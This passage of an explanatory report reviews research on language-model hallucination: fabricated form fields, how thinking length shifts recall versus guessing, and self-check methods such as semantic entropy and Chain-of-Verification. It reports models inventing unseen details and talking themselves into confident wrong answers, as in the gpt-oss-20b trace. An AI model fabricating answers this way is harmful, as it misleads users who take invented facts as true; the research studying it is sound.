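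The sharp initial rise is weak evidence about tone, because the task changed along with the force of the wording. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question about visibility, for which "no" is a complete and correct answer, while the second asks for a transcription that can't exist. The published fifth prompt for clocks even asks for "the name on the clock" instead of the time. The results are still reasonable evidence that harsher wording doesn't steadily increase invention, at least in small models. Perhaps a hostile order looks more like something a model should refuse than a polite request does.

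### A study that found no invented answers

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, reports a very different result. Five models read extracts of between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens from the "Book of Veyra", a program-generated text about 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, each with a few attributes such as a star's name or a guild's founding year. The models then answered questions, some of which asked for facts that were not in the text. In 5,760 such probes, the models did not invent any answers.

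The scoring treats any refusal as correct, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Refusals did become common in long texts. When a question contained a false statement about Veyra, for instance, Haiku refused 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens, up from 0% at 2,000. But up to 64,000 tokens, all five models also answered at least 98% of the questions whose answers were in the text, so at those lengths they could clearly tell whether a fact was there.

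The 5,760 probes come from only about 120 questions. Eliav used 20 questions about absent facts at each of six lengths, and repeated them across models, attempts and four layouts of the text. All the questions concern one fictional world with a very regular structure, so the result is strong evidence only about looking up a missing entry in a supplied text.

The most obvious difference from PhantomFill is the format of the answer. Eliav varied the layout of the text the models read but not the form of their replies, so the models could always say that the information was missing. This fits GPT-5.5's results, since it was honest whenever it had that option. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently in the two studies even with no form to fill in. It invented none of Veyra's missing facts in Eliav's study, but in PhantomFill it described the mood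 of an unseen crowd in 55% of its prose answers.

The kind of question probably matters too. A text either states a guild's founding year or gives no hint of it. But people routinely infer a mood from indirect signs, and thousands of likes look like one. GPT-5.5 showed the same split within each support form, where it always supplied a feeling and never a quote. Some of what PhantomFill counts as fabrication may therefore be overconfident inference, though it still misleads someone who reads "frustrated" in a database and takes it for a fact.

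A third difference is how much a missing item resembles real ones. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on completely made-up artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones, perhaps because the training data contained some traces of the obscure ones. But made-up names don't always make models more cautious. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested accepted made-up JavaScript packages 94% of the time, but misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. A name like dotenv-vault-lite is built from familiar parts and gives no hint that anything is wrong. A model reading about Veyra can search the text for the missing fact, while a model without access to a package registry can rely only on its memory.

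PhantomFill and the Veyra study each had a single author, who wrote the inputs or the programs that generate them. The studies therefore show what can happen under particular conditions, not how often it happens in real software. Nobody has yet asked for Veyra's missing facts in a form with required fields, which would show whether the form alone can make a model invent something it would otherwise leave out.

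## What thinking before answering does to recall and guessing

Thinking before answering clearly helps with a maths problem, where a model can build on each step it writes down. Its use is less obvious for a question such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, because there are no steps to work through and the model either learned the name in training or didn't.

Yet thinking does change the answers to such questions, and researchers seem to disagree about whether it improves them. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two kinds of experiment. Thinking usually improves the answers in experiments that compare a model that thinks with the same model answering immediately. In experiments that compare short thinking with long thinking, the extra length has often added few correct answers and, in some models, many wrong ones.

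### Recall with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that let the user switch thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in its answers can't come from differences in what it has learned. Each model answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. The tests were closed-book, so the models couldn't search the web or consult documents.

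The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while k = 100 shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA.

About 90% of the SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact. Thinking helped no more on questions that need several steps or some reasoning than it did on the simple ones. The comparison is imprecise because there were few such questions, but it suggests that thinking mainly helped the models find facts rather than combine them.

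Pass@k is a generous measure because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. A model that gives the right name once and wrong names 99 times gets full credit at k = 100, even if the right name was a lucky guess. Most users ask only once, but thinking still substantially raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt, from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions.

### Extra computation and related facts

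One possible explanation is that the content of the thinking hardly matters. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so any text before the answer gives it more chance to retrieve a fact. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from the model being in its thinking mode.

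One question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, Flash answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking text only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single sentence did not. On SimpleQA, the benefit of filler grew with its length up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

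The second explanation is that the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. When they asked Flash for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, it named Jitari Malla. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra, the correct answer.

To isolate this effect, the researchers extracted the facts from each trace (the text a model writes while thinking). They removed any that restated the question or revealed the answer, then gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while filler of similar length did considerably worse. In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king when given the list without him, but named the seventh when given filler.

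Gekhman and colleagues credit most of the benefit to related facts, but that conclusion depends on looking at many attempts. On a single attempt, filler alone supplied 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained on SimpleQA and 9.7 of the 11.2 on EntityQuestions. Extra computation may therefore account for much of the improvement a user notices, while related facts widen the range of answers a model can reach over many attempts. These controlled experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the balance could differ in other models.

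### Invented facts along the way

The facts that prime an answer come from the same memory as the answer, and a model can make them up too. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 reasoning traces for each question and used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA, traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

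Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so traces with false facts would be less accurate overall even if those facts didn't cause the wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate of the first group against that of the second. A line through the points had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

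This is weaker evidence than the raw gap because a success rate based on ten traces is noisy, and noise in the clean rates would flatten the line somewhat even if false facts did no harm. An invented fact in the trace is at least a useful warning sign, whether or not it causes the error.

Keeping only the reasoning traces whose facts had all passed the check raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This makes little sense for everyday use, since a system that can look up every intermediate fact could usually look up the answer too. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding traces that pass the check during training instead.

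### Stored facts that a model can't reach

If thinking helps a model find facts, it should help most with facts that are in the weights but hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, empty shelves are facts a model never stored, and lost keys are facts it stored but can't retrieve.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears. With thinking off, the model then had to complete the statement or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task more than half the time.

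The study tested whether each model could recall the fact without the article by asking four questions. Two asked for the club and two for the band, in different wordings. To pass, the model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time. The study covered 13 models and about 4.5 million answers.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

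| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, of those stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It also helped more when a question reversed the order in which the article presented the fact. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on the others.

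In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall. For facts they had not stored, the figure was 5–20% (one of the paper's captions gives 15% as the upper limit). If thinking worked mainly through clever guesses, it should have helped more with the unstored facts. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, which counts against the idea that they succeed by trying a wider variety of answers.

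Even the "rare" facts come from subjects with a Wikipedia page, unlike a private person's birthday that appears once in the training data or never. The results therefore don't show that frontier models know nearly everything and only need time to remember it. The test for whether a fact is stored also includes about 100 words of the original article. The model may sometimes be able to work the fact out from that text, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

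The study also can't show what thinking does to guessing. It prompted the models to give only an answer, and they did so more than 95% of the time. It didn't score the few responses without an answer. So the models usually answered even when they had no fact to recall, with or without thinking.

### Errors and abstentions with a little thinking

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted errors and abstentions as well as correct answers. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, when given it, both abstained on over 80% of questions.

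The table shows how six models' results on 800 SimpleQA questions changed when they went from no thinking to a modest amount, averaging between about 190 and 620 tokens. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
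| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |

GPT-5 had the best result. With thinking, its correct answers doubled and its errors fell, as we would expect if thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but couldn't otherwise recall. The two small Qwen models recalled no more than before, perhaps because they had stored few of these facts, but thinking turned many of their wrong answers into abstentions. It cut Qwen3-8B's errors by more than half, an improvement that accuracy alone doesn't show.

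Thinking first, by contrast, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers by 9.8 points and its wrong answers by 19, because the model attempted many more questions. Its selective accuracy rose only from 30% to 32%. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments found that thinking improved the same model's recall. The two results are compatible because thinking helped Flash recall more facts and also made it guess more often.

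Thinking made a much larger difference on FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, such as "Which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died?" Thinking lets the model work through the steps these questions require. Without it, GPT-5 answered 14.6% correctly, got 10.4% wrong and abstained on the other 75%. With thinking, its correct answers rose to 64.9% and its errors to 15.4%.

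### Longer thinking and more guesses

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how longer thinking affects models that already think before answering. They tested 14 models on SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, a set of factual questions like those people type into a search engine. For some models they raised the reasoning effort, and for others the number of tokens allowed for thinking. With five small open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking.

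More thinking hardly changed accuracy in most cases. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no effect on its score. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and then stopped improving. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, but mainly because their smallest token limit cut the thinking off before it was complete.

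Errors, by contrast, rose considerably in several models. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With 800 questions, chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points, but not increases this large.

Adding brief thinking and extending it can have opposite effects, so the two comparisons need to be kept separate. In GPT-5 mini, brief thinking cut errors from 82.4% to 40.6%, but extending it from about 300 to 3,300 tokens reversed more than a third of that reduction.

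When correct answers stay level and wrong ones increase, the additional errors must come from questions the model used to leave unanswered. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by examining every question that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort. On SimpleQA, the model had abstained on 95% of these questions at low effort and answered only 5% correctly, so long thinking rarely spoiled a correct answer. On the other two benchmarks, over 85% of the new errors came from earlier abstentions.

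Two models made fewer errors with longer thinking, but they didn't remember more either. Errors on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, 93% became abstentions and 7% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 89% became abstentions. Longer thinking thus made these two models less willing to answer, while it made the other kind more willing.

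Some abstentions at low effort happened only because the model ran out of thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked for the amount of a bail bond set in 2006. With 256 tokens for thinking, it had only planned how to search its memory when the tokens ran out, and it replied "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it reported that it seemed to be getting confirmation and gave a wrong amount. Cutting thinking short is not a reliable safeguard, however, since it made invented answers more common in the experiments on unsolvable maths problems described earlier.

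### How a trace arrives at a wrong answer

The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest how longer thinking leads to a guess. One question was about the year AAAI, an association for AI research, recognized a researcher. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it suggested 2005 with a "maybe", then referred to the researcher's CV and to a list on the association's website, neither of which it could open. By the end it wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

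Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Factual priming would predict a similar effect, because if true facts in a trace make the right answer easier to retrieve, invented ones that fit a wrong answer should make that answer more probable. Each time the model writes "2005", the date also becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token.

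The researchers also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in a trace. On SimpleQA, the average position moved from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, and on FRAMES from 68.2% to 26.3%. The model probably took longer to come up with the wrong answer at high effort, although the researchers describe it as appearing earlier. High-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, so 17.2% of one is roughly three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a low-effort trace. The clearer change is that the model kept returning to the wrong answer at high effort, where more than four-fifths of the average SimpleQA trace came after it first appeared.

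This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one small model and nobody removed the invented details from the traces to see whether the model would then abstain. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

Training is another possible explanation. *AbstentionBench* compared models before and after reasoning training and found that it reduced abstention by 24% on average. This fits the earlier evidence that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to answer questions they should decline. A model trained this way may use extra thinking time to find something to say. Both explanations could be true, since a trained tendency to reach an answer would also favour traces that build a case for one.

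### What a fixed model can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer thinking can't be expected to help with arbitrary facts. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, such as a particular person's birthday. Let $\hat{p}$ be the trained model, $T$ everything it writes while thinking, and $\hat{R}$ its final response. The correct answer can influence the model only through training. It can influence the thinking only through the model, and the response only through the thinking:

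$$A \longrightarrow \hat{p} \longrightarrow T \longrightarrow \hat{R}.$$

The mutual information between two quantities, written $I$, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated. A step in such a chain can lose information about $A$ but can't add any, which mathematicians call the data-processing inequality. Therefore

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A; T \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A; \hat{p} \mid c).$$

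A model's response can't contain more information about a person's birthday than its weights do, however long the model thinks. Asking the model many times and combining the answers doesn't add information either, because every answer comes from the same weights.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Write $i$ for the information about the answer in the weights, the last quantity above. If there are $m$ possible answers and each is equally likely before training, the chance of a correct response is at most

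$$\frac{i + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, $i$ is zero and $m$ is 365. The limit is then 0.69/5.90, so the model can give the right date at most 12% of the time. The limit is loose, since a blind guess is right only 0.3% of the time, but it stays the same however long the model thinks.

The theorem limits how many correct answers a model can give but doesn't predict how many wrong ones it will give. Suppose a model is asked for 100 birthdays it doesn't know, and it answers 10 after thinking briefly and 60 after thinking at length. It gets almost none right in either case, so its errors rise by about 50. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will attempt more questions after thinking longer, but experiments have found that models often do.

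The limit is also consistent with the gains in recall, because $I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$ covers everything in the weights, including facts the model can't retrieve immediately. Thinking can draw on plenty of information about the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues studied, but on none about an unknown birthday. Many real questions fall between these cases. For example, a person's name may hint at their nationality or decade of birth, which thinking can use to improve a guess but not to establish the answer.

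Searching the web gives a model information it didn't learn in training. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut errors from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised errors by over 10 percentage points. Extra thinking therefore helps much more with finding and reading evidence than with trying to remember it.

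### The same model at several settings in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, covers later models, several of them at more than one setting. The table uses its figures from early 2026. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published accuracy and guess rate, and the remaining responses are abstentions and partly correct answers.

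| Model | Setting | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 28% | 62% | 86% |
| | low | 37% | 47% | 76% |
| | medium | 39% | 49% | 80% |
| | high | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 18% | 72% | 88% |
| | medium | 22% | 33% | 42% |
| | high | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | no thinking | 29% | 43% | 61% |
| | medium | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| | extra high | 44% | 45% | 80% |
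| gpt-oss-120b | low | 16% | 66% | 78% |
| | high | 22% | 72% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 47% | 45% | 85% |
| | high | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no thinking | 45% | 42% | 76% |
| | maximum | 46% | 33% | 61% |

Models again did better with a moderate amount of thinking than with little or none. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 all gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones at their first thinking setting. Thinking barely increased Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers, but it lowered the error rate by 9 points.

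Beyond that first setting, results differ more between models than in the earlier study. GPT-5 mini follows the earlier pattern, with correct answers rising 2 points from medium to high effort and wrong answers rising 8. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b gained about as many errors as correct answers. From low to high effort, GPT-5's correct answers rose 3 points and its errors about one point, a better tradeoff than on SimpleQA.

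Gemini 3 Pro is a clear exception. Longer thinking at high effort raised its share of correct answers by 9 points and lowered its share of wrong answers by 5. Its guess rate still rose from 85% to 91%. This is another case where the guess rate is misleading when read without accuracy.

The newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, list Claude Fable 5.2 only at its three highest effort levels. This October 2026 revision drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

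| Claude Fable 5.2 | Correct | Net score | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

Errors didn't rise with effort here, but the differences are tiny. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a one-point change could be chance. All three settings also involve a lot of thinking, so they don't show how errors change between a little thinking and a lot.

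Results on the older version of the test were similar in September 2026. On Jackson and colleagues' benchmark page, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly at extra high effort and 67% at maximum. For leading models near their highest effort settings, more thinking seems to add very little recall and do little harm.

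In the early 2026 results, long thinking still made some models guess more, but we can no longer assume it will do so in a given model, and the damage is often smaller than Zhao and colleagues found. Someone choosing a thinking setting for factual questions should compare the model's counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers across settings, including a low one.

Changes to a model's training can affect guessing far more than its effort setting does. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guess rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. By contrast, Anthropic says in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

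## Asking a model to check its own answer

A model that thinks before answering doesn't always test its answer. A self-check makes the test a separate step with its own instructions. Many self-checks need no retraining or outside source, so anyone who can send requests to a model can add one. A self-check can't supply a birthday the model never learned, but it may reveal that the model is guessing, and the software can then withhold the answer.

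### Comparing an answer with other samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned that a model that has learned about a person will give much the same facts each time it describes them, while invented details will vary. Their method takes a finished answer and asks the model the same question 20 more times, at a setting that makes the output vary. For each sentence of the answer, a language model then judges whether each sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 15 samples don't support a date of birth and 5 do, the sentence scores 0.75. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the sentences that score above it.

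The researchers tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators found only 27% of the sentences fully accurate. The method scored 67 out of 100 at picking out the accurate sentences, compared with 54 for GPT-3's own token probabilities and 27 for a random ranking.

This method takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one required generating 20 more passages and making about 160 yes-or-no judgements. Fewer extra passages may be enough, since using four instead of 20 only lowered the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76.

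### Counting meanings instead of words

Samples can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital, but a measure based on tokens treats them as different. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

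The software samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

(This is the simpler version, which works without access to the model's probabilities. The other version uses them to weight the clusters.)

Suppose six of ten answers give one birthday, three give another and one gives a third. The entropy is then

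$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different birthdays would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A system that withholds answers when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would abstain in the 6/3/1 case, even if the six matching answers were correct.

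Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, semantic entropy ranked the correct one as more reliable 79% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true gave the right ranking about 70% of the time.

The clustering can also go wrong. A Llama 2 model, asked what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely invention.

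### Errors that repeat every time

The entropy formula doesn't depend on which cluster is true. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT both depend only on the model's own output distribution. Two questions with the same spread of answers therefore get the same score, regardless of which answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check has the same weakness.

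Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their method for arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample, not for errors that repeat. Its success suggested that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors in the models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion weights. That share may be falling. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while errors that repeat across samples stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method in that study struggled with the repeated errors. Because different models often repeat different errors, the paper's remedy is to add evidence from a second model's activations. This helped, but the check then depends on another model and is no longer a self-check.

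### Fact-checking a draft with separate questions

A model may also know enough to correct a draft without having used that knowledge while writing it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to make use of this with a four-step procedure:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
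3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers.

In one example, a model asked for politicians born in New York drafts a list of Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg, so only Trump belongs on the list. Across a set of such requests, only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

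The third step works best if the model can't see the draft. If it can see a false birthplace there, it is more likely to repeat it in the check, as happens with errors in a long reasoning trace. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared versions of the procedure on 56 requests for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace.

| Llama 65B | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share right |
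|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered one by one | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Hiding the draft removed more wrong names while removing almost no additional right ones. The difference between the last two rows is weak evidence because there were so few requests, but hiding the draft also helped on a harder set of lists and on biographies.

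The lists lost 77% of their wrong names but also more than a third of their right ones, a loss the researchers describe as relatively small. The tradeoff was much better for biographies, where the researchers added a step that compares each answer with the draft. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore went from roughly 9.3 supported facts to 8.8, while its unsupported facts fell by half, from about 7.3 to 3.5.

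Open questions such as "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" worked somewhat better than yes-or-no questions, because a yes-or-no question repeats a claim from the model's draft, and models tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

Chain-of-Verification can fail if the model never learned the fact, because its answer to the verification question is then a second guess. If the two guesses differ, the revised answer can drop the claim, but if they match, the error stays. On very rare facts, a commercial system that searched for documents did better than Chain-of-Verification. The gains were measured on Llama 65B, which is several generations old, so their sizes are mainly of historical interest.

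### Critique and revision

The most familiar self-check is to show the model its draft and ask for criticism and a better version. *Towards Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Self Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this to medical questions. The model generates relevant background knowledge as well as an answer, and uses feedback to improve both over repeated rounds. In automatic and human evaluations, this procedure reduced hallucination more than the comparison methods did.

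*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much worse results on reasoning. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again in light of the review. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
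|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, common sense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

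Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed the model towards one of them. GPT-4-Turbo was tested on only 200 questions per task, so its losses are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

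Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to software that checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so a review could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7% with the answer key, but fell by about half after one review without it.

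In another case, the review instructions were better than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first request for a writing task, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

These experiments scored answers only as right or wrong, so a model that changed a wrong answer to "I don't know" after reviewing it would have received no credit for the change.

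### Critique on newer models

Later studies have had more mixed results. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' step-by-step solutions and let the models continue. A range of open models often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by returning to the right value without mentioning the error. This is good evidence that models can recover from an error while reasoning. But unlike a planted error, an invented birthday may not contradict anything else the model can see or work out, so this ability may not help there.

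*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models overlook errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from someone else.

Greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured how many of their own errors three models fixed without outside feedback. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and a Claude model fixed 29.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the DeepSeek model, because the few questions it got wrong were probably the hardest. The Claude model flagged only about 10% of its errors but fixed 29%, so much of its improvement must have come from answering again rather than from recognising what was wrong. When the models had to say where the error was and then received that location as a hint, they fixed fewer errors, and the Claude model's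 rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%.

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues retested a simple form of self-reflection in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026). The model sees its answer, judges it true or false, and abstains if it judges it false. They used four open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and nine sets of questions. A decision counted as right if the model kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. Across the models and question sets, 55.5% of decisions were right, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered this to 53.0%. The researchers cite Ji and colleagues' work as the basis for this check, but it leaves out the rounds of gathering knowledge and revising, so we can infer little from these results about the full medical method.

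The wording of a critique prompt might still matter. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses one that tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to identify a specific mistake, and not to give a replacement answer. This at least avoids hinting that something must be wrong.

Even so, recent work hasn't overturned the main finding from 2023. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 case study of six frontier models, still describes self-correction without outside feedback as limited. It also found that a model's explanation of its own error can be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A convincing critique is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the real problem.

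### Inferring which question the model answered

Gourabathina and colleagues propose that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one it received. For example, it may fill in a missing detail and then solve the completed problem. Their own method, Trace Inversion, is based on this idea and doesn't check whether the answer is right.

The model first answers the question with written reasoning. In a new request, it sees only that reasoning and has to reconstruct the question. Three checks then compare the reconstruction with the original question. The first measures the similarity of their numerical representations, the second asks the model whether they have the same intent and context, and the third uses a separate guard model, Granite Guardian, to judge whether the reconstruction is grounded in the original. If at least two checks find a mismatch,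 the system abstains.

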